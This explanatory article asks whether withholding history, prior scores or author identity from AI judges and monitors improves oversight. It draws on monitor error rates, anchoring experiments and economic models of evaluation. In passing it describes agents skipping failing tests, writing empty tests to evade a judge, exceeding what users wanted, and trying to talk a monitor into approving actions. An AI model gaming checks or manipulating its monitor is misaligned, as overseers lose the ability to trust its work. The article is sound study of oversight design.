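# Does Limiting What an AI Judge Remembers Improve Oversight?

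## What does an AI judge remember, and what can be withheld from it?

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or approves work, usually another AI model's. Developers turned to such judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which compare an output with a fixed reference answer, work poorly on open-ended tasks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic arrangement as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), in which the judge J takes an item x and a supplied context C and returns a verdict ŷ. The item might be an essay, a piece of code, or the log of a run by an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser. C is whatever else the developer supplies, such as a marking scheme, a reference answer or the verdict on an earlier draft. Blinding means deliberately leaving something out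 of C so that it cannot affect ŷ.

Scoring is the simplest job. The judge grades each answer or picks the better of two. Developers use the results to rank models, filter machine-written training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce answers that score highly. A systematic error in the judge can then pass into the model it helps to train.

A judge can also review finished work and report what is wrong with it. The AI company Anthropic runs AI review on nearly every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) its engineers open. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of pull requests that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted AI review. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. A human still gives the final approval.

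The remaining job is monitoring. A monitor is an AI judge that watches an agent's actions and flags or blocks harmful ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one that checks risky commands before they run, and since August 2026 it has been the default on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Cursor is another coding tool, and its makers report that their monitor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews.

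### Context, stored memory and weights

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A program sends it a block of text, called its context, and the model answers from that text and its training. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's standard interface as stateless by default, meaning that a developer who wants to continue a conversation must send the full history with each request. OpenAI describes its own text requests the same way. When a judge appears to remember yesterday's patch, a program has included that patch in the new context.

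Both companies can also store conversations. OpenAI can attach a stored conversation to the next request, and it saves responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic's equivalent, still in beta, deletes a conversation at most an hour after its last use. With storage, developers don't have to resend the old text themselves, but the model still receives it through its context. Anthropic's interface also lets developers write the model's earlier messages, so an experimenter can give a judge a history that includes a verdict it never gave.

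Software can add history to a model's context without anyone choosing each item. When a conversation nears the maximum length of the context, the application has the model summarise it and continues from the summary, which may drop details. Many products also keep written notes. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the example of a user who states a preference on Tuesday and sees it applied in a new conversation on Thursday, because the software has inserted a note before the first message. Claude Code also loads a project file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation. Opening a new window therefore does not guarantee a fresh session, in the strict sense of a new context that holds only the instructions and the item to be judged. If the project file contains the line "our billing code is well tested", every reviewer that loads the file reads that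 claim before it starts reviewing.

Training leaves a different kind of memory in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. The weights carry facts, habits and mistakes into every session, and blinding does not change them. A judge that has learned something false about a payment library will get it wrong with or without history, and if the same model wrote the code, it has probably made the same mistake. According to UT Austin slides on code review, a reviewer from the builder's own model family has the same blind spots as the builder.

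### What a developer can take away

Suppose an online bookshop charges some customers twice when they press "Pay" twice. A coding agent writes a patch (a code change) that disables the button after the first press. An AI judge gives it 2 out of 5 because reloading the page brings the button back. The agent then submits a second draft that makes the server refuse a second payment for the same order. In the first row of the table, the judge can see everything, and each later row removes one more kind of information.

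| Taken away | What goes with it | What the judge still has |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Second draft, instructions, earlier score, working conversation, author's name, agent's explanation, past records |
| Earlier scores | The 2 out of 5 and the label "attempt 2" | Second draft, instructions, working conversation, author's name, agent's explanation, past records |
| The working conversation | The user's requests, the agent's failed attempts, the test output | Second draft, instructions, author's name, agent's explanation, past records |
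| The author's name | The name and version of the model | Second draft, instructions, agent's explanation, past records |
| The agent's explanation | A covering note: "Double charges are now impossible" | Second draft, instructions, past records |
| Records of past sessions | A note that three weeks ago the agent skipped a failing test | Second draft and instructions |

The last row is a fresh session. Anthropic recommends something close to it for checking Claude Code's work, with a reviewer that sees only the changed lines and the criteria, not the reasoning that led to the change. But the order of the rows is arbitrary, and developers can choose any combination of information to show the judge. Claude Code's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, while the software removes the agent's prose and tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains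 that the prose is removed so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision.

Withholding a fact from the judge takes more care than the table suggests, because the same fact can appear in several places. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists ways an old score can reach a later judge: as a tag on a revision, as a label from an earlier stage of a pipeline, or as the result of an earlier round of self-evaluation. In the paper's experiment, the tag was a short block with the attempt number and the prior score. Deleting such a block from the bookshop's patch would achieve little if the agent's covering note began "This fixes the problem that lost the first draft three points". Similarly, removing the author's name may leave other identity cues, meaning anything that could show the judge who or what produced the work, such as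 a signature in the code or a habitual turn of phrase.

A developer can also easily withhold too much. If the user said at the start of the working conversation that nobody may alter the payments database, a judge that can't see the conversation can't enforce that rule. The developer can copy the rule into the judge's instructions and withhold the rest, but only if somebody remembers that the rule matters.

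### Why developers keep history

Cost is one reason, because providers bill text by the token, which is a word fragment. Suppose the instructions and project files come to 20,000 tokens and the developer has ten patches of 1,000 tokens each. Putting all ten into a single prompt uses 30,000 tokens of input, while ten fresh sessions use 210,000. A running conversation that takes the patches one by one uses 255,000, before counting the judge's replies, because each request includes all the earlier ones, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in such a chain as input. Providers reduce the cost with caching, which reuses the processing of text the model has already read. Fresh sessions also benefit from caching if they all open with the same instructions and files. Anthropic's monitor uses caching this way. Its fast first stage and slower second stage receive the same prompt apart from the final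 instruction, so the second stage reads almost everything from the cache.

Asking the agent that wrote the patch to check it in the same session saves work, because the agent has already read the files. But its earlier choices are still in the context, so "agreement is the easy continuation", according to the slides from UT Austin.

Memory also provides continuity. Saved sessions let a developer return to a long task without explaining it again, and a judge that can read its first verdict can check whether the second draft deals with the reloaded page. Memory can also make a judge more consistent. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that AI judges of code approximate human preferences on average, but that their decisions are sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the prompt design. The makers of Cursor ran their monitor repeatedly on the same cases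 to find the unstable ones. An agent cannot satisfy a judge that demands a server-side check on Monday and objects to it on Tuesday. Showing the judge its Monday verdict is the quickest remedy, but it also makes the second verdict less independent of the first. Most of the judging systems that You and colleagues surveyed keep a short buffer within a single run, and few carry experience from one case to the next.

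### How to measure a judge

Most of the usual measures come from counting right and wrong flags. The first five rows of the table use an example with 1,000 patches, of which 100 are faulty. The judge flags 120 patches, and 80 of those are faulty.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | Share of bad items the judge lets through | 20 of 100 faulty patches: 20% |
| False-positive rate | Share of good items it wrongly flags | 40 of 900 good patches: 4.4% |
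| Recall | Share of bad items it catches | 80 of 100 faulty patches: 80% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are right | 80 of 120 flags: 67% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random bad item gets a higher suspicion score than a random good one | Bad items score 9, 7 and 4, good ones 5 and 2: five of six pairs in the right order, 0.83 |
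| Cohen's d | Difference between two average scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation | Averages of 3.8 and 4.2, standard deviation 0.8: d = −0.5 |

Reducing a monitor's false alarms tends to increase the number of dangerous actions it misses. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor, which leans towards blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The dangerous actions were a small sample of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A fair comparison of the two designs needs both rates, because each design does better on one of them.

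Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common bad items are. If the judge in the table reviewed another 1,000 patches, of which only 10 were faulty, and both its error rates stayed the same, it would catch 8 faulty patches and wrongly flag 44 good ones. Its precision would drop from 67% to 15%. This problem always affects monitors, because most of what an agent does is harmless.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures performance without requiring a cut-off between flagging and passing. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Google's tutorial *Classification* recommends AUROC for comparing two models when good and bad items are roughly balanced.

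Cohen's d is useful for measuring how far a piece of context has moved a judge's scores, because it requires only two sets of scores and no correct answers. It is the difference between the two average scores divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of the two variances. A d of 0.5 therefore means that the averages lie half a standard deviation apart. Researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that Cohen himself acknowledged these thresholds were arbitrary. A small shift can matter a great deal when many items score close to the pass mark.

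### What counts as better oversight

The plainest improvement is more correct verdicts, meaning fewer misses for the same number of false alarms, or fewer false alarms for the same number of misses. A judge that simply flags more patches misses fewer bad ones but raises more false alarms, so it is no better at telling good patches from bad. To measure correctness, researchers need to know the truth independently, from human labels, tests the agent never saw, or faults they planted themselves.

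Better oversight can also mean verdicts that don't change with irrelevant facts. Kapetanovic and colleagues test for this by showing a judge the same answer with no history, with a note that it is a revision, and with a prior score attached. Independence requires the average score to be the same in all three cases. They drew the prior scores at random, so those scores carried no information about quality. The test needs no answer key, but a judge that gives everything 3 out of 5 also passes. Someone also has to decide which facts are irrelevant. The bookshop's agent skipped a test three weeks ago, which has no bearing on whether the new patch works but might be a good reason to examine the patch more closely.

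A group of judges does better when its members make different errors. Suppose two judges each let through 20 of 100 faulty patches. If they miss the same 20, the second judge adds nothing, but if their misses are statistically independent, only about 4 faulty patches get past both. Some of the systems that You and colleagues describe therefore keep the assessments separate until a last step combines them. This keeps one judge's opinion out of another's context, but two fresh sessions of the same model share weights, so they may still miss the same patches.

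## How could a judge that knows less judge better?

The case against blinding starts from a theorem in statistics. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information without assuming a particular use for them. An experiment here is any observation whose result depends on an unknown fact, such as a judge's reading of a patch that may be faulty. A decision problem is a list of possible actions, with the loss each would bring for each possible state of the unknown fact. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a person who sees A can keep expected losses at least as low as a person who sees B.

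Blackwell proved that A is more informative than B whenever B is a garbled copy of A, meaning that someone could produce B's result from A's alone by discarding part of it or adding random noise. The 1951 paper proves the converse only for facts with two possible values, and Blackwell extended it in 1953. Blinding doesn't require the converse, because a context with the earlier score deleted is a garbled copy of the full context. An ideal judge could ignore the score and return the same verdict it would have returned without it, so on average seeing the score can't make its verdicts worse. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the result for Bayesian decision makers, who update their probabilities correctly on what they see and choose the action with the best expected outcome.

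The judge in the earlier example flags 80 of 100 faulty patches and 40 of 900 good ones. Suppose it can also read records of past sessions, and that a note about a skipped test turns up for half of the faulty patches and a tenth of the good ones. These rates are the same whether or not the judge flagged the patch. Among the 880 patches the judge would have passed, 96 have a note, and 10 of those are faulty. If a false alarm counts as 1 penalty point and a missed fault as 20, the judge's errors without the notes total 40 + 20 × 20 = 440 points. If it also flags the 96, it raises 86 more false alarms but catches 10 more faults, and the total falls to 326. If a missed fault counts as only 5 points, flagging the 96 adds 86 points and removes only 50, so an ideal judge reads the notes and passes the patches anyway, and the notes neither help nor hurt its decisions.

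The theorem applies to a judge who uses every fact correctly, whose verdict is not combined with another, and whose reading does not affect the work. Each of these conditions can fail for AI judges.

### Information the judge misuses

If a missed fault still carries a penalty of 5 units and the judge flags every patch that comes with a note, the penalties for its errors total 176 units, compared with 140 for a judge that never saw the notes. The notes are true and bear on whether a patch is faulty, but the judge does worse with them because it gives them too much weight.

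When verdicts are scores, there is an exact answer to how much weight is too much. Suppose the judge's own reading of a patch misses the true quality by an error with variance s², and an earlier score misses it by an independent error with variance t², both errors averaging zero. A judge that gives the earlier score weight w and its own reading weight 1 − w has an error variance of

(1 − w)²s² + w²t²

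The best weight for the earlier score is w* = s²/(s² + t²). A judge that never saw the score has an error variance of s², and a judge that saw it has the same variance when w = 2w*. So the earlier score helps as long as the judge gives it less than twice the best weight.

If the judge's reading is typically off by one point and the earlier score by three, the best weight for the earlier score is 0.1, which lowers the variance from 1 to 0.9. At a weight of 0.2 the variance is back to 1, and at 0.3 it is 1.3. Moderately overusing such a poor score can therefore do more harm than using it perfectly does good. An earlier score as accurate as the judge's own reading is much safer to show, since the best weight is one half and any weight between 0 and 1 gives a lower variance than not seeing the score. The prior scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment were random, so the best weight was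 zero and any anchoring on them could only do harm.

Deleting the score is more reliable than telling the judge to disregard it, provided that nothing useful is deleted with it. If the score stays in the judge's context, a developer can find out whether the instruction works only by testing it.

Knowing less can help a judge that can't use the relevant part of some information without being influenced by the rest. In the auditions that Droege (2019) models in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, a musician's CV shows where they trained, which is evidence of ability, but also reveals their gender. The evaluator can't commit to using only the relevant part, so the choice is between seeing the whole CV and using a screen. The paper opens with the musician Julie Landsman recalling auditions without screens: "I began to listen with my eyes". Telling an AI judge which model wrote a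 patch raises a similar problem, because the model's name is evidence of how often its code is likely to be wrong but may also trigger a prejudice.

### Verdicts that share an error

Developers sometimes average the scores of several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Let judge i give the score q + eᵢ, where q is the true quality, each error eᵢ has mean zero and variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of n scores is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

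[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

When r = 0, the variance is s²/n, as it is for independent judges. With five judges and r = 0.5, it is 0.6s². Dividing s² by the variance gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is about 1.7 in this example.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 2 judges | Worth of 5 judges | Worth of 10 judges | Upper limit |
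|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a developer who pays for a thousand judges still gets the accuracy of two.

Shared model weights cause some of the correlation between judges' errors, even in fresh sessions, but judges who read the same history also pick up its errors. Suppose five judges read a patch with independent errors of variance s², and each also sees the same earlier score, which has an independent error of the same variance. Each judge correctly gives the score and its own reading equal weight, which reduces its error variance from s² to 0.5s². But all five verdicts now contain the earlier score's error, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and their average has an error variance of 0.3s². Without the score, the average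 would have had an error variance of 0.2s². Seeing the score therefore makes the panel's average less accurate even though it makes each judge more accurate, because the score gets half the weight in the average when the most accurate weighting would give it a sixth.

Two judges are enough to produce the same effect. Judge 1 reports its own reading, x₁. Judge 2 sees that report and combines it with its own equally accurate and independent reading, x₂, to give (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is the best estimate anyone could make from the two. A program then averages the two reports:

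½x₁ + ½ × (x₁ + x₂)/2 = ¾x₁ + ¼x₂

The variance is (9/16 + 1/16)s² = 0.625s², a quarter more than the 0.5s² of a plain average of x₁ and x₂. It is higher because the program counted x₁ twice, once directly and once inside judge 2's report, not because judge 2 made a mistake. If the program had used only judge 2's report, the variance would have been 0.5s².

The harm therefore depends on who combines the reports. A developer who plans to average them, or to release a patch once two reviewers have approved it, should keep each reviewer from reading the other's verdict, or the second approval will partly repeat the first. If the last judge makes the decision, it can see everything, as long as it weighs what it reads correctly. In principle the program could also undo the overlap, because x₂ is twice judge 2's report minus x₁, but this requires judge 2 to apply a known formula, which a language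 model doesn't do.

### How the judged party responds

The calculations so far assume that the work stays the same whatever the judge sees. If the party being judged knows what the judge will see, it may do different work, and economists have modelled several ways in which this can hurt the judge. Their models usually have an employer who wants good work and a worker who wants pay or a reputation. The same problem can arise with an AI agent that wants neither, because when a judge's scores supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the behaviour that training strengthens depends on what the judge could see. The models don't apply to an agent that receives no further training and has no information about its judge, because it has no way to respond.

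Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, recalls that the economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that extra information about a worker never hurts an employer under moral hazard, when the employer can't be sure how hard the worker is trying. In that setting, the employer can write a contract that ties pay to whatever they observe. Extra information can hurt an employer who can't commit to such a contract in advance.

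#### Threats that knowledge weakens

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that an employer's threats can become less credible when information about a worker's performance is easier to get. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss anyone with bad results. If the employer can easily find out why the results were bad, they will sometimes learn that the worker was capable but unlucky, and will prefer to keep them. The worker foresees this and has less reason to work hard. An employer who can't easily investigate can't tell bad luck from incompetence, so they carry out the threat and the worker takes it seriously.

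The argument holds only if the relationship continues after the bad result and the employer is free to renegotiate. If the employer could commit to the dismissal rule whatever they later learned, extra information would do no harm and they should take it. In the bookshop, the equivalent threat is a rule that any patch that fails a hidden test goes back to the agent. If a program enforces that rule automatically, the judge can read anything. A judge that can waive the rule is in the same position as the employer in Crémer's argument, especially if it also reads the agent's persuasive account of why the failure doesn't matter.

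Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, finds that cutting the flow of information between the two sides can also strengthen a worker's incentive to reveal what they privately know. The case for distance therefore doesn't depend on hidden effort.

#### Workers who do what looks clever

In Prat's model the danger is conformity, and effort plays no part. The worker chooses an action, 0 or 1, which is right if it matches an unknown state, also 0 or 1. The worker gets a private hint about the state. Able workers get better hints, but neither the worker nor the employer knows whether this worker is able. The worker cares only about how able the employer thinks they are. The employer wants the right action and also wants to learn whether the worker is able, because the employer can replace them later.

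Prat gives an example in which half of all workers are able and the two states are equally likely. An able worker's hint about the state is always right in state 1 but no better than a coin flip in state 0. Other workers' hints are no better than a coin flip in either state. If the employer sees only whether the action succeeded, the worker does best by following the hint, since success raises the employer's opinion of them. The action then succeeds five times in eight.

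Now let the employer see the action as well as its success, which also reveals the state. If workers went on following their hints, the employer would put these probabilities on the worker being able:

| | The state was 1 | The state was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker chose 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Worker chose 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing 1 never looks worse than choosing 0, and when the state is 1 it looks much better. A worker whose hint was 0 therefore chooses 1 anyway, so following the hint can't be an equilibrium. In the remaining equilibria, the worker's choice doesn't depend on the hint. The action is right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about ability.

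A coding agent could be in the same position. Suppose it has found evidence that the bookshop's double charges come from the bank's system repeating requests, while most good engineers would suspect the "Pay" button. A judge that scores the agent's choice of fix by what it expects a good engineer to do will reward changing the button, whereas a judge that scores only whether the double charges stop will reward the agent for using its evidence.

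Informed evaluation wins in Prat's model when neither hint reflects much better on the worker than the other. Let D₁ be the able worker's advantage over other workers in the probability of recognising state 1, and D₀ the same advantage for state 0. If hint 1 is the more flattering one, the employer should look at the action if and only if

D₀/D₁ ≥ (odds of state 1) × P(hint 1 in state 0) / P(hint 1 in state 1)

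In the example, D₀ is zero and the right-hand side is 2/3, so the condition fails and the employer should not look. The condition would hold if able workers recognised state 0 at least three-quarters of the time. Workers would then follow their hints even when observed, and the employer would get equally good decisions and better information about ability.

Once the worker has acted, the employer always gains by looking, so a promise not to look works only if the employer can't break it. For an AI judge, this means the software has to withhold the information, because a judge that can open the agent's log whenever it seems useful hasn't committed to not looking.

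Prat also shows that observing actions is safer the more reliably the employer observes their consequences, because only the fear of a visible failure keeps the employee from conforming. Sweden's freedom of information law fits this pattern, since citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. For AI oversight, this suggests showing the judge an agent's choices mainly where tests will reveal whether the work succeeded.

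The real-world evidence Prat offers is suggestive at best. Josef Lakonishok and colleagues found in 1992 that American pension funds, whose clients talk to the managers about strategy, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. The theory predicts this, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways too.

#### Different standards for different authors

In *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, Taylor and Yildirim (2011) ask when an evaluator should know who did the work. In their model, the evaluator sees an imperfect signal of a project's quality and can't commit in advance to a standard for accepting it. The evaluator's only choice at the outset is between informed review, which reveals the author's ability, and blind review, which hides it. Informed review makes the evaluator too strict with weak authors and too lenient with strong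 ones, compared with a standard that balances choosing good projects against encouraging effort.

An evaluator can reason correctly and still weaken authors' incentive to try. Suppose it accepts any project that is at least 75% likely to be good. Strong authors produce good work 90% of the time, so the evaluator accepts their projects even when the review evidence is three to one against. Weak authors succeed 30% of the time, so their projects need evidence of seven to one in favour. Each acceptance is sensible by itself, but a strong author will probably pass without trying hard, and a weak one may conclude that trying is hopeless.

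Blind review holds everyone to the same standard and often gives better incentives, but it discards useful evidence about which projects are good. Taylor and Yildirim find that the evaluator prefers informed review when most authors have low ability, when acceptance is worth little to them, or when the quality signal is imprecise, and prefers blind review under the opposite conditions. Part of the reason, Droege explains, is that picking out good projects matters more than encouraging effort when most authors are weak, and that knowing the author's ability tells the evaluator a lot more when the signal is imprecise. By the same logic, the author's name is less useful to a judge that can run thorough tests on a patch than to one that must assess a vague research proposal.

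The evaluator in Taylor and Yildirim's model has no prejudice. Droege adds prejudice by subtracting a fixed penalty from the evaluator's payoff whenever they hire a woman. If the penalty is large enough, the evaluator does better with blind auditions even after counting the penalty, because the screen gives able women a reason to prepare well while musicians of low ability stay away. An evaluator with little prejudice prefers informed auditions. If luck plays a large enough part in performances, blind auditions may not benefit even a highly prejudiced evaluator.

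Developers can also deal with reactions without hiding anything from the judge. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022) describes a field experiment in which Chinese state employees who were uncertain about who would evaluate them had less reason to try to influence a particular evaluator and performed significantly better. A developer could similarly draw each judge at random from several models, so that an agent in training can't adapt to one model's preferences.

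### Weighing a piece of history

Together these arguments suggest a test for each item that a developer might show a judge. The item belongs in the context if

value when used correctly > cost of misuse + cost of double counting + cost of the reactions it invites

The left side is never negative, by Blackwell's theorem. It is zero for a random earlier score, so any harm from including the score is a reason to leave it out. The developer has to estimate both sides for information that would change an ideal judge's verdict. The harm can also be negative, as when an agent stops skipping tests because it has learned that the judge will find out.

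The bookshop's notes about skipped tests can go from helping a judge to hurting it. If a missed fault counts as a loss of 20 units, the notes save 114 units per 1,000 patches for a judge that uses them well. Suppose that training against this judge teaches the agent to write empty tests instead of skipping them, and that notes now turn up for only a fifth of the faulty patches. Flagging the noted patches that the judge would otherwise have passed would catch 4 faults, saving 80 units, but raise 86 false alarms. An ideal judge would go back to ignoring the notes, and a judge that still trusted them would do slightly worse than one that couldn't see them.

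A developer can easily measure some of this by giving the judge the same patches with and without the notes and comparing its errors. The difference is the benefit of the notes minus the harm from misusing them. Running the whole panel both ways, with its usual rule for combining verdicts, also includes the harm from double counting. Neither comparison measures the agent's reactions, because the agent wrote the patches before the judge's context changed. To measure those, the developer would have to train separate agents under each arrangement and compare their work.

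## Do earlier verdicts bias the next one?

Researchers can easily test how earlier verdicts affect an AI judge by showing it the same work with and without them. These verdicts can be a score for the same item, verdicts on other items in the same conversation, or other judges' votes. Experiments since 2024 have found that all three change AI judges' decisions. The direction of the change varies, and some changes are improvements.

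### A score for the same item

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.0. The texts covered four kinds of task: summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2, which was not a judge, wrote them to be "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers checked each one by hand.

Every judge scored every text under three conditions: a baseline with no history, a note that the text was a revision, and a note that also gave an attempt number and a random prior score. The prior scores were between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark, because a draft that has passed doesn't come back for another review. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is), and 185,271 calls returned a valid score. The table compares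 the third condition with the baseline.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

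For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero. The two increases in the last column are too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The size of a score change does not reliably predict how many decisions change. Scores from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B shifted by almost the same amount, but Qwen's pass rate fell nearly three times as far, because the size of that drop depends on how many scores lie just above 4.0.

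These results are less general than the large number of calls makes them look. The calls measure each judge's average precisely on 20 texts, but the uncertainty about other texts is much larger. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25. All eight models are also well behind the current frontier. The effect was weak on code review, where scores fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 in each of the other categories.

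A change in scores doesn't show which score is right, so the researchers also used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, each of which people had assigned to one of three classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it judged them without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers replaced the correct label with a wrong one. Seeing the planted label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to that label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without one.

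Every earlier label in this test was deliberately wrong. The classifier's real labels were about as accurate as GPT-4.1's unaided judgments. The classifier was right on 219 of the 441 messages, and the percentages above imply that GPT-4.1 was right on 215. The test shows that wrong labels lower GPT-4.1's accuracy, but not whether showing it the classifier's real mix of right and wrong labels would lower accuracy overall.

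Telling the judge to be careful had mixed results. GPT-4.1's score for one summary fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 when the prompt required it to analyse each criterion before scoring, and 0.46 when the prompt warned it to disregard prior scores and revision notes. The warning worked better on the compliance messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the planted label. But even the warned judge corrected fewer of the old classifier's errors when it saw the label, 22.5% instead of 29.7%. With step-by-step reasoning, the label lowered accuracy on the compliance messages from 68.0% to 62.6%. A developer who relies on a warning would have to test it on each task.

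### Verdicts on other items

A judge that reviews patches in one conversation has ten of its own verdicts in its context when it reaches the eleventh patch. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how a run of earlier verdicts affects the answers of 12 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers already filled in. These earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or an even mix.

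The history changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. Chance explains little of this, because about 97% of a model's answers agreed when it judged the same item ten times in fresh sessions. Temkit puts the average shift at about five percentage points (Cohen's d = −0.17). The shift was larger (−0.36) on items where the model's fresh-session answers were almost evenly split, and smaller (−0.15) where they were unanimous. Ten of the 12 models shifted significantly, although one, Qwen3 4B, moved in the opposite direction from the rest.

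Fifty earlier turns moved verdicts about as much as five did. In a follow-up with two models, five lopsided turns had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, came at the end, or were spread through it. Another follow-up replaced 50 mixed verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The shift on code items dropped from 30 percentage points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect therefore comes from the earlier verdicts, not from the length of the conversation.

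The data support the claim that earlier verdicts shift later ones, but not a confident prediction of the direction. Temkit describes a pull towards "no" that is strongest after negative histories and appears even after balanced ones. But the paper defines its bias score as the increase in whichever answer dominated the history, and the average score after mostly negative histories is −0.11. Read literally, this means that the models said "no" less often after those histories. Two other results fit the literal reading. The measured probability that two models would answer "yes" to code items rose after both positive and negative histories. And in the paper's five most extreme examples, GPT-4.1 Nano went from ten "no" answers out of ten to ten "yes" answers after a negative history.

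The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Temkit's software could not read 7.1% of the responses as "yes" or "no". Most of those came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave long conditional answers. The overall d could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

Temkit wrote the histories in advance, but in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), three judges built up their own by accepting or rejecting the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals straight after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance. Even an unbiased judge could show up to 3.4 points of this gap, because each batch contained the same 30 proposals and rejecting one leaves slightly better ones to come. But the effect remained in Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 after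 a statistical adjustment for the quality of each proposal. These judges became a little stricter after accepting a proposal, rather than tending to repeat their last verdict.

The other items in a batch can change many individual verdicts without making the judge less accurate on average. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) put the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25. Moving to a new batch changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers with five small open-weight models, and 6–15% with four larger models. Rewording the instructions changed far fewer decisions. Yet each small model's AUROC, measured against human labels, stayed within about 0.03 of its value when the model graded items one at a time. One student's correct answer about an organism's range of tolerance was graded "correct" on its own, "partial" in two batches and "correct"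 in a third. A developer who checks only average accuracy would miss such changes to individual grades.

Xie and Alanwar show why a small disturbance to scores can overturn so many decisions. Suppose the judge passes an item when an underlying score exceeds a threshold, and the scores of the same item in two batches follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. If the threshold lies at the median, the two decisions differ with probability

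arccos(ρ) / π

The share of decisions that change is 4.5% at a correlation of 0.99 and 14.4% at 0.9. Decisions about items far from the threshold are less likely to change, which is probably why only 2.9–3.9% changed when the models judged whether product reviews were positive, a task that was easy for them.

The researchers also edited the batches to see which part of the context mattered. Replacing the judge's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. If a developer hid the verdicts but kept the neighbouring texts, much of the context's influence on decisions would therefore remain.

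The studies' results conflict for code. Earlier verdicts changed 29% of Temkit's code decisions and only 6% of the meal decisions, whereas Kapetanovic and colleagues found the weakest effect in code review. The wording of the question may explain the difference. "Is this code production-ready?" is a vague question, and five outside annotators agreed poorly about which of Temkit's code items were clear-cut. Whether a patch stops double charges is a more definite question for a judge.

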